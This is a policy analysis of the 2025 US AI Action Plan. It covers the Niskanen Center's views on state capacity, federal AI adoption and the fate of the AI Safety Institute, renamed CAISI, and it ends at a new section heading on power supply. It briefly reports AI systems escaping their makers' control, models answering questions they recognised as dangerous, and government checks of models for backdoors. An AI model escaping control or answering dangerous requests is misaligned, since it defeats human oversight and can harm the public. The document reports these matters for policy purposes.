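# The Niskanen Center's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan

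## What did the White House ask, and what did the Niskanen Center answer?

The White House published the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy plan for artificial intelligence, on 23 July 2025. Five months earlier, its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had issued a request for information, a federal notice that invites public comment before officials write a policy. OSTP received more than 10,000 replies, including one from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank whose subjects include state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its policy goals.

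About a dozen searches turned up no copy of the Niskanen Center's submission to OSTP, so its contents are unconfirmed, and a comparison between the Center and the plan has to rest on the Center's other publications. Those publications give a reasonable idea of what the Center believes, but they are a poor guide to which points it would have included in a submission, because a respondent with 15 pages to persuade one administration picks a few points and drops the rest.

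### The request

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "AI dominance" and called for an action plan to do so. Trump's science adviser, the "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and the National Security Advisor were to lead the work. Brookings noted that they had 180 days. That period ended on 22 July, the day before the plan came out.

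The *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February. It was formally a National Science Foundation notice, and the foundation's office for coordinating federal research on networking and information technology (NITRD) collected the comments for OSTP. Anyone could reply by email or post through 15 March. Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages.

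The question was loaded. OSTP wanted "priority policy actions" that would keep the United States ahead and stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and the notice included a paragraph blaming Biden's order for hampering them in this way. Respondents could still ask for more federal oversight, but they had to argue against the premise.

The list of suggested topics was much broader than the framing. It had about twenty entries, from chips, data centres and energy to intellectual property, procurement and export controls. OSTP also invited comments on any other relevant AI policy topic and encouraged respondents to propose concrete actions. The list did not name energy permitting or the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office for testing advanced AI, but permitting fit easily under "data centers" and "energy consumption and efficiency", and the institute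 under "technical and safety standards". The government's own ability to use AI came under "application and use" and "procurement".

Immigration was also missing, unless "education and workforce" is read to include it. Brookings pointed out that Trump's January order had not mentioned loosening immigration restrictions either, whereas Biden had listed attracting the world's AI talent as a priority.

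OSTP promised to consider the comments, but every submission had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution". So if a passage in the plan resembles a think tank's proposal, the drafters may have taken it from that think tank, taken it from one of several others with the same idea, or thought of it themselves. A match between a submission and the plan would be evidence of agreement, but only weak evidence of influence.

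In a later notice in the Federal Register (2025), dated 29 April, OSTP and NITRD asked for ideas for a national strategic plan on AI research and development, and said that responses to the February request would inform that plan too. A proposal left out of the Action Plan could therefore still have been considered for the strategic plan. The strategic plan has a longer horizon, which NITRD (2025) described as covering the federal government's role in AI research over the next three to five years.

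### The Niskanen Center

Jerry Taylor and Joe Coon founded the Niskanen Center in early 2015. Most of its first staff came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, which they had left after a fight over its leadership in 2012. The Center is named after William Niskanen, an economic adviser to Ronald Reagan and later Cato's chairman. It started out libertarian but now calls itself moderate. It supports both free markets and an effective welfare state, so commentators have called it everything from centre-right to "liberaltarian".

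The Niskanen Center works on climate change, immigration, social insurance, health care and civil liberties. It supports a carbon tax and more legal immigration, which put it at odds with the Trump administration. Its interests come closest to the administration's through its part in the "abundance" movement, whose members argue that governments should make it easier to build things. The Center says its main audience is "Washington insiders", and it tries to build up moderate factions inside both parties. Its revenue was about $10 million in 2024, which makes it a mid-sized think tank at most. Ted Gayer, an economist who came from the Brookings Institution, was president both when the White House issued its request and when it published the plan. He stepped down in February 2026 amid a wave of resignations by senior staff, and R.J. Lyman is now president.

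### Why a missing copy proves little

The Center may have replied even though no reply turned up in the searches. The searches returned no pages at all from the Center's own website, where a think tank would normally post such a document, so they were not a thorough test.

The federal archive is also awkward to search by name, because some file names include the organisation and others have only a number. *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (Williams, 2025), for example, clearly comes from that advocacy group, but its file is labelled only "AI RFI 2025 1486", so a search of file names for the group would miss it. NITRD provides an official table that matches document numbers to respondents, which can be used to check whether the Center filed.

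Press coverage is no substitute for the comments themselves. Just Security opened its overview of them with a list of ten respondents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks, then added "other organizations". The ten do not include Niskanen or hundreds of other organisations that replied.

The law firm Mintz (2025) reported on 21 March that OSTP had received 8,755 comments. The government posted 10,068 comments on 24 April. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, staff had already removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The March figure was presumably an early tally.

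### What the other respondents wanted

Most of the 10,068 comments in the docket were protests about copyright. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on technology policy, used AI to extract the recommendations from every response and put them in a searchable database. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 of the responses, or about 93%, came from individuals. Around 95% of those were about AI and copyright, many of them about the effect on artists. Over 90% were extremely short, negative and without policy substance.

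That leaves 755 responses. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, gave the same number in its own analysis for comments from companies, nonprofits, non-federal governments and professional bodies. IFP counted slightly fewer organisations, 721, and considered their submissions the most likely to contain substantive ideas. On either count, a think tank was competing for the drafters' attention with several hundred others rather than ten thousand.

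IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations in all. It published counts for eight topics close to its own interests:

| Topic | Recommendations | Examples of what respondents asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits for energy projects, narrower environmental review, federal land for data centres |
| Security | 721 | Research on protecting model weights, security standards for leading AI developers |
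| Talent and education | 662 | Immigration reform for AI specialists, retraining for displaced workers, AI teaching in schools |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | Standard tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting, a well-funded federal team of AI experts |
| Government procurement | 476 | Quicker security approval for AI products, contracts that pay for results |
| Basic science | 462 | More federal research money, shared computing power for academics |
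| Export controls | 194 | A bigger budget for enforcement, controls on more chips, easier licences for trusted partners |
| Open source | 156 | Funding for open models, evaluation of their risks |

One recommendation could have several topic labels, so the rows overlap. Two of the three most popular topics, "standards & regulation" and "data & IP", have no row because IFP gave no count for them. The counts of how often people asked for something also don't measure how good their arguments were.

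Still, the table helps in judging any one think tank's positions. Infrastructure accounts for nearly a quarter of the recommendations, including requests for general reform of environmental review and specific help for power lines. Support for the AI Safety Institute, or something like it, appeared under both security and evidence of risks. Proposals on hiring and procurement were also common. OSTP therefore received similar advice from many respondents in all three areas where the Center's positions bear on the plan, which makes it even harder to credit an outcome to any one of them.

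Among the respondents, industry associations tended to emphasize infrastructure and deregulation. The leading AI developers also pressed for both, while avoiding topics such as ethics and evidence of risks. Advocacy groups tended to focus on civil rights and intellectual property, and think tanks on security and export controls, which Niskanen does not usually cover.

Many respondents also named the part of government they wanted to act. They named the Department of Commerce most often, in about 12% of the recommendations. Within the department, they focused mostly on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the AI Safety Institute. NIST and the institute together accounted for 8% of the recommendations that named someone to carry them out.

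### The plan that came out

The White House titled the finished document *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, OSTP developed it, with the policy adviser Dean Ball as the main staff drafter, and it sets out more than 90 federal actions. The document is 28 pages long, so most items are short.

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international engagement. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, described the strategy as led by the executive branch, "with minimal reliance on Congress". This limited what the plan could deliver, because agencies can rewrite guidance, change how they buy software and speed up some of their own procedures, but they cannot amend a statute or approve their own funding.

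Within each pillar, the drafters stated a goal in a paragraph or so and then listed "Recommended Policy Actions", often with a lead agency. The passage on free speech, which ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, is typical. It recommends that the Commerce Department, through NIST, revise a framework for managing AI risks to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It also recommends that the government contract only with those developers of leading language models who keep their systems "free from top-down ideological bias", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name of the AI Safety Institute, evaluate Chinese models. Removing the references to climate change shows how far the administration was from the Niskanen Center on climate, even if they agreed on some points about building infrastructure.

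The plan's "recommended" actions do not bind the agencies it names. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and IAPP explained that these do bind federal agencies, within the limits of presidential power. The orders cover "woke AI" in government, exports of American AI technology, and faster federal permits for data centres. The permitting order gave that part of the infrastructure agenda a legal force that most of the plan's 90-odd actions lacked when the plan came out.

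## Did the Action Plan improve the government's ability to carry out policy?

There is little evidence so far that agencies carry out policy better than they did before the Action Plan. The plan did more to give federal employees AI tools than to change the rules they work under, and by late 2026 the tools had arrived in large numbers. But the Niskanen Center's writers on state capacity think the rules are the bigger problem.

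### Why the Center thinks government fails

In December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration, the Center published its account of state capacity, *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024), addressed to the incoming administration and Congress. Jennifer Pahlka is a senior fellow at the Center, and Andrew Greenway had co-written a similar report for Britain's new government.

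The Niskanen Center's comments start with procedure. When critics distrust an agency, they demand more safeguards, and officials go along because having followed the rules is a good defence when something goes wrong. The extra steps slow the agency down, its results get worse, and the critics trust it even less. The Defense Department's procurement framework has grown from seven pages to more than 2,000. Lawsuits make this worse because opponents can challenge a decision over a procedural fault without showing that the decision did any harm.

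Rules also get stricter as they pass down through government. Congress sets out a broad principle, each layer of the bureaucracy turns it into more specific guidance, and the people doing the work end up with no room for judgment. Pahlka and Greenway call this the "cascade of rigidity".

In an earlier essay on AI in government, Pahlka (2024) described how the hiring process nearly stopped the Pentagon from hiring someone who had already shown he could do the job. In 2017 the Defense Digital Service ran a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. His résumé listed the programming tools he had used. The human resources (HR) employee who screened it saw no connection with the job description, which asked for a "wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques", and rejected him. When the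 team asked HR to speak to Cable, HR advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

Congress wanted to stop patronage and bias. Agencies decided that the safest way to comply was to let only HR specialists assess candidates in the early rounds. No law required this, but many officials now believe it is illegal to let data scientists assess candidates for data science jobs.

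Pahlka and Greenway also blame poor feedback, since officials who find that a programme isn't working as Congress intended usually have to carry it out as written. They say that politicians keep adding goals without dropping old ones, and that agencies have outsourced so much that they often can't judge what contractors are selling them. On outsourcing, they cite Zachary Liscow of Yale, who found that one extra state transport employee per thousand residents goes with a 26% lower cost per mile of highway. That is a correlation, and most of the paper's other evidence is individual cases. The cases show that these failures happen, but not how much of the government's poor performance they explain.

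### What the Center's writers would change

Pahlka and Greenway put civil service reform first. About 90% of federal hiring relies solely on applicants' ratings of themselves and an HR check of their résumés, and only 51% of job postings that use this method lead to an offer. They would phase out self-assessment for most jobs within two years, give hiring managers a larger role in selection and cut the number of ways to contest disciplinary action. They would also have the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's HR agency, leave more decisions to other agencies. They would keep the principle of hiring on merit rather than return to patronage, and would ask Congress to protect the civil service's independence.

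The Niskanen Center would next cut procedure. It says leaders should ask what harm each requirement is meant to prevent, whether it does so in practice, and whether the protection justifies the burden. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 is an obvious candidate, because agencies wait nine months on average for approval to collect information from the public. The Center also wants Congress to amend the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, to limit frivolous lawsuits. It warns against making special exceptions for favoured tasks, which complicates the whole system, and against cutting compliance staff without cutting compliance work, which can slow everyone else down.

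The authors put technology after hiring and procedure because they think agencies can't get it right until they have dealt with those. They want Congress to fund software continuously, so that a permanent team can keep improving it, rather than as a project that ends. They also want more money for the government's central digital teams, and shared platforms so that agencies stop rebuilding the same components. They thought Biden's AI safeguards were reasonable on paper but likely to become barriers. One reason, according to Pahlka's essay, is that Biden's order called for public consultation. Notice-and-comment rulemaking, an established federal way of doing that, takes four years on average, and by then the AI system in question would be long out of date.

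Their last remedy is to test policies on a small scale and revise them based on the results. Their best example is Universal Credit, which merged six British welfare payments. After three years and £425 million, it had not delivered a working service to any claimant. A new team of about 15 people then tried a version on 100 claimants in one part of London. They found problems within weeks, and they had a minister who could change the policy on the spot. Universal Credit now serves more than five million households. American agencies would find this approach harder to copy, because British ministers sit in Parliament and can make small legal changes quickly.

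### What the plan offered

The administration had addressed part of this agenda before the plan came out. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), its budget office issued two revised policies in April 2025 to make it easier for agencies to use and buy AI. The plan, as reproduced by ETO, credits these policies with removing "onerous rules" from the Biden years and adds six measures on AI in government. Two measures from other parts of the plan are also relevant.

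| Measure in the plan | Closest remedy | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A procurement "toolbox", run by the General Services Administration (GSA), from which any agency can choose among AI models | Shared platforms | Well |
| A programme to transfer AI tools and uses between agencies | Shared platforms | Well |
| Access to leading language models, with training, for all staff whose work could benefit | Digital infrastructure | Partly: supplies tools and some skills |
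| A talent exchange that lends AI specialists to other agencies | Hiring | Partly: moves existing staff around |
| AI pilots at agencies that provide major public services | Testing and feedback | Partly: no route for results to change policy |
| A formal council of agencies' chief AI officers | None directly | Could ease coordination or add a layer |
| A review of federal rules that hinder AI | Cutting procedure | Partly: covers AI only |
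| A Defense Department list of tasks to streamline and automate | Cutting procedure | Partly: one department |

The two sharing measures are the best match because agencies would not each have to buy and test the same thing. The other measures have weaknesses that Pahlka and Greenway had already described. A review that removes rules only where they obstruct AI could create the kind of exception they warn about, in which an agency could buy a chatbot quickly but still have to wait nine months to survey the people who use it. They also distinguish continuous testing from pilots, where learning tends to stop once the rollout begins.

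The Plan requires agencies to provide access to language models, but Pahlka argues that ordering an agency to do something doesn't help it do so, because agencies already have more mandates than they can treat as priorities. This mandate at least includes training. She also feared that chief AI officers would become another approval step for purchases, and a council alone won't prevent that.

However, the plan's rule against buying language models with "top-down ideological bias" tends to make it harder for the government to carry out policy, because it adds a condition to federal contracts. Pahlka and Greenway object to how such conditions pile up, even when there is a good reason for each.

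The plan does not address the rest of their agenda, including firing, self-assessment in hiring, the Paperwork Reduction Act, lawsuits over procedure, continuous funding for software and the way Congress and inspectors general oversee agencies. Some of these omissions are unsurprising in an AI strategy, particularly one designed to rely on Congress as little as possible. But the omissions include the reforms the Center's writers ranked highest.

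### Tools first or institutions first?

Samuel Hammond made the best case for putting adoption first. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), a comment sent to OSTP on 14 March, he argued that widespread AI could overwhelm public institutions even if nobody misused it. Cheap AI lawyers could bring more cases than courts can handle, AI could design more drugs than regulators can review, and AI could write more comments on proposed rules than officials can read. Hammond thought this risk was manageable "if and only if" the public sector adopts AI as fast as the private sector. He wanted a few general-purpose models cleared for use across government, and he wanted agencies to accept each other's security approvals.

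He welcomed the plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the plan came out, and praised its toolbox, sharing programme and access measure. He argued that the access measure reverses the burden of proof, since a chief AI officer now has to justify withholding a tool. He faulted the plan for having no strategy on government surveillance, which AI makes much cheaper.

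Ann Lewis (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center. She warned of "faster inefficiency", where AI speeds up one step but the steps around it stay slow. In her hypothetical example, OPM uses AI to extract data from scanned retirement files, but staff still have to fetch the paper originals from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania, so pensioners wait almost as long as before. She also expected vendors to get much of the benefit, because agencies outsource most of their technology and often can't keep any savings under budget rules.

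Lewis considered the objection that AI may soon be capable enough to make institutional reform unnecessary. She replied that governments were very far from that point, partly because AI was not yet capable enough and partly because an AI system can act only within the permissions, data access and legal authority that an agency gives it. The second reason is stronger, because claims about what AI can do go out of date quickly, and better models don't by themselves give anyone authority to skip an approval.

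Hammond and Lewis differ mainly over urgency. Hammond also wants "fundamental process reform", for example in drug approval, and Lewis also wants agencies to experiment with AI now, starting with low-risk work. If Hammond is right about how soon the flood will come, agencies can't wait for civil service reform before they adopt AI. But Lewis's argument still applies to what they adopt, because a court that uses AI to summarise filings is still exposed to the flood if a judge has to hear every case.

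### Federal AI use in practice

AI adoption has grown. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses self-reported by 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year and about five times the 2023 total. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software. The count excludes the Defense Department.

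The growth is concentrated in large agencies, which accounted for 76% of the uses. Eleven small agencies had only 60 between them. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not reached deployment. That could mean projects get stuck, as Lewis would expect, but a high share of pilots is also normal when the total is rising this fast. Brookings has no comparable count for companies, so its figures can't show whether government is keeping pace with them, as Hammond wants.

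The staffing figures support Lewis's view more clearly. Of roughly 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016, just under 3% mentioned AI skills. Such advertisements reached 318 in 2024, during a Biden hiring drive, but there were only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the time of the study. The administration's workforce cuts may also have removed many recent AI hires, because staff on probation are easier to dismiss. Outside the plan, the government has tried to improve hiring through efforts such as the US Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. But 18F, a team of technologists in the GSA, no longer exists, and the US Digital Service, one of the central teams that Pahlka and Greenway wanted Congress to fund, has become the US DOGE Service.

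Brookings also found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details, compared with about half of those still in development. Agencies may be building more of their newer projects themselves, or they may build prototypes but need vendors to finish them. Either way, they need staff who can supervise the work. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information on managing risks.

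The plan's shared tools have made the most visible progress. GovCIO's *One Year Later* lists USAi, a GSA platform launched in August 2025 where agencies can test and use AI models, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which had passed 1.5 million active users by June 2026. It doesn't list the talent exchange or the capability-sharing programme, though that doesn't prove they have stalled. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's recommendations but described delivery on procurement as still under way. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70% of OPM staff were using language models by September 2026.

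In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't trigger the stricter risk rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Such software might well have recognised the skills on Jack Cable's résumé. Pahlka and Greenway had suggested this use, provided that HR teams take responsibility for the quality of their hires as well as for following the process.

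Agencies now have to budget for these tools. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reported in October that USAi is becoming a paid service. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that the government-wide ChatGPT deal charges by consumption. Consumption pricing suits a technology with unpredictable demand but fits poorly with federal budgeting, because agencies begin planning a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. Pahlka and Greenway describe a GSA engineer who tried to buy cloud computing on similar terms about a decade earlier. The contracting officer explained that the purchase needed a set quantity, like an order for 100 sandbags.

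Staff cuts are a more serious constraint. An Agriculture Department technology official called it "untenable" to keep a human checking the department's AI (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, October 2026). Lewis had said that even modest government AI systems require three things, including continuing human oversight.

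## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but its work stayed much the same. The Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks the next month. As of late 2026, it still tests AI models and issues guidance, but it has a very small budget and no permanent director. Other parts of the government made the year's big decisions about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

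The Niskanen Center has no confirmed position on AISI. Pahlka and Greenway complain that agencies often can't judge the technology they buy. That would fit an argument for keeping AI experts in government, but they were writing about government technology in general.

### Why its survival was in doubt

The Biden administration created AISI in 2023 and placed it in NIST. Dean Ball, who later helped draft the plan, described the institute's work in early 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The institute studied whether frontier models could help malicious people cause catastrophes, such as biological attacks or large-scale cyberattacks. Leading developers had agreed to let it test their models for major risks before release. It had no regulatory powers, so it could not stop a release, whatever it found.

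By March 2025, when comments to OSTP were due, the institute's future looked uncertain. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had set much of the institute's agenda. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and news outlets reported that month that NIST was preparing to lay off hundreds of probationary employees.

Probation is a trial period for new hires, and sometimes for people who have transferred or become managers. On Trump's first day back, OPM sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing staff on probation. Ball pointed out that this described nearly everyone at AISI, so a general cost-cutting measure could have emptied the institute without anyone deciding to close it. OPM later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute kept operating. It also took on new work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through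 CAISSI partnership* (2026) dates the institute's research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, to February 2025.

### The argument over keeping it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, made a stronger AISI the first recommendation in its comment to OSTP. It thought frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or deadly pathogens within a few years, and that AISI had the technical skill to keep the White House informed as the risks changed. It also wanted AISI to evaluate foreign models such as China's DeepSeek R1 to measure the American lead, and to send its findings to the National Security Council and OSTP. This was a shrewd pitch to an administration that had asked how to stay ahead and had little interest in Biden's safety agenda.

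IFP made a similar case in a 2026 paper on CAISI's funding. It argued that developers keep much of what they know secret because they are competing with each other, and that what becomes public tends to circulate among experts rather than officials. The government therefore needs its own team, in IFP's view, to answer questions such as how far behind Chinese developers are. IFP's best evidence was the response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

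The main objection to AISI was political. Many people in Washington believed that it was helping to make AI "woke" or to censor it. Ball had some sympathy for this worry. He thought the Biden administration had made AI safety polarising by stretching the term to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to existential risk. But he thought the critics had blamed the wrong office. AISI's staff were mostly concerned with catastrophes, and he knew of no "woke" document that they had published. NIST, its parent agency, had taken up bias and misinformation, for example in its AI risk management framework.

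Ball's reply answers well the accusation people were making, because anyone could check what AISI had published. It doesn't rule out a later administration using such an office for political ends.

Ball also answered those who called catastrophic risks science fiction. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic thought its next model might well need stricter safeguards. He argued that sceptics had to explain why both companies were wrong or lying. AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful, as a sceptic could point out, and that is a reason for the government to check their claims.

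Ball wanted AISI to do more than study catastrophes. He imagined a hospital choosing an AI system for its paperwork. The hospital's regulator tells it to do a good job and to report how it will, but doesn't know what a good job would be, so the hospital writes a longer report that doesn't show whether the system works. AISI could not write tests for every industry, but it could publish open-source tools and guidance so that others could write them.

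### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". So Ball had not won that argument, but he got most of what he wanted because the office stayed open.

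Like AISI, CAISI had no powers and relied on voluntary agreements with developers. It stayed in NIST and still tested for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The mission changed more. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". It would assess foreign AI systems, check them for hidden backdoors, and compare them with American ones. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task is in tension with the others because it makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it evaluates.

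Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In a statement for ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Most of the six tasks were testing or closely related to it, which favours MacKenzie's reading. But Carvao had a point about accountability, because none of the tasks was to publish the test results.

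### What the plan asks CAISI to do

The Action Plan built on this mission, and its most important task for CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI should also work with industry to make sure that incident response teams' standards and "fly-away kits" cover AI. According to the law firm Akin Gump, CAISI is to work with the Energy Department and the National Security Council to assess the security implications of foreign frontier projects.

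In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put the section on frontier-model evaluations first. He added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

IFP combined the plan's tasks with those from Lutnick's announcement and estimated what each group would cost per year:

| Group of tasks | Examples | Cost |
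|---|---|---|
| Bring expertise into government | Hire leading researchers, hold AI hackathons, work with the defence research agency DARPA on understanding and controlling AI | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | Build tests for dangerous capabilities, set standards for secure data centres and incident response | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI and run the tests | Evaluate American and foreign models, check Chinese models for propaganda and backdoors, help set up a centre for sharing reports of AI threats | $13.7 million |
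| Share findings and coordinate | Hold meetings twice a year, take part in international standards bodies, help developers protect their technology | $10.2 million |

These groups add up to $52 million. Computing, contractors and support staff bring the total to as much as $84 million. IFP also estimated the cost of a limited version at $26 million. This version could run basic evaluations but would have to skip the hackathons and the work with DARPA.

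The $84 million figure is useful because IFP built it up from staff numbers and checked it against similar organisations, though IFP wants CAISI to grow. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does. That figure is less useful because testing a model doesn't cost more for a bigger government.

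### Money, staff and legal status

By any of these estimates, CAISI is underfunded. It had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the price of IFP's limited version, but prepared the request before Mythos came out. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, still puts the allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

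The leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has filled in since.

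The US institute has less than a third as many staff as the UK institute, but Transformer reports that many people consider them some of the best technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

CAISI's responsibilities also had no basis in statute as of mid-2026, so an administration could drop them without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte in June to write them into law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The administration had requested more than $20 million.

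A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also have CAISI license private auditors of AI models, making CAISI more like a regulator. But the draft would override state AI laws, which most Democrats thought too sweeping, and their opposition left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

### What CAISI has produced

CAISI has kept working throughout. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST also lists joint work with the UK institute and an agreement to help the GSA evaluate models for USAi.

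CAISI's small team also assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was ready about three weeks after the model's release in June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. ARI had wanted AISI to give the White House facts like these.

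The partnership with Scale took longer, releasing its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, 20 months after the agreement. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, a subject the government chose. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. It tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the answers right, while the best got about 67%. Scale's research lead told FedScoop she was most surprised that models usually answered questions even after recognising them as potentially dangerous.

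Progress on incident response has been slower still. Ten months after the plan came out, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, was still "sketching the problem space". By early December 2026, though, CAISI had published key practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, as well as draft guidance on measuring the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

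It is harder to know what CAISI has found in American models. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments, and in August members of Congress started asking why. But NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, so the halt can't have been complete. The administration may have held back reports on American models while allowing those on Chinese ones, though neither Transformer nor the Associated Press explains the policy.

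### Who made the decisions on frontier models

Transformer argues that the government has sidelined CAISI. Its main evidence is the administration's decision in mid-2026 to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but CAISI's results seem to have had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision after a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

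Transformer adds that the companies' own reports on these models list several flaws found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

On 2 June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but CAISI's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. The NSA is well suited to this job because it knows far more about hacking than NIST does, but the order took part of the plan's most important task away from CAISI.

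The order also asks developers of covered models to give agencies and some trusted companies access 30 days before release (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers can decline, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment.

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. On 3 December the White House set the first deadlines, saying that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This leaves much of the checking to the companies and the auditors they pay.

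CAISI got another new name in the autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The official task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change in who CAISI answers to could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more influence and money. That hope is reasonable, since CAISI had test results on Anthropic's technology in mid-2026 and nobody had to act on them. But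 the White House has already removed one director within days, and the administration has stopped some of CAISI's reports, so CAISI's staff would have little protection if they found something unwelcome.

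## Did the Action Plan remove the obstacles to new power supply?

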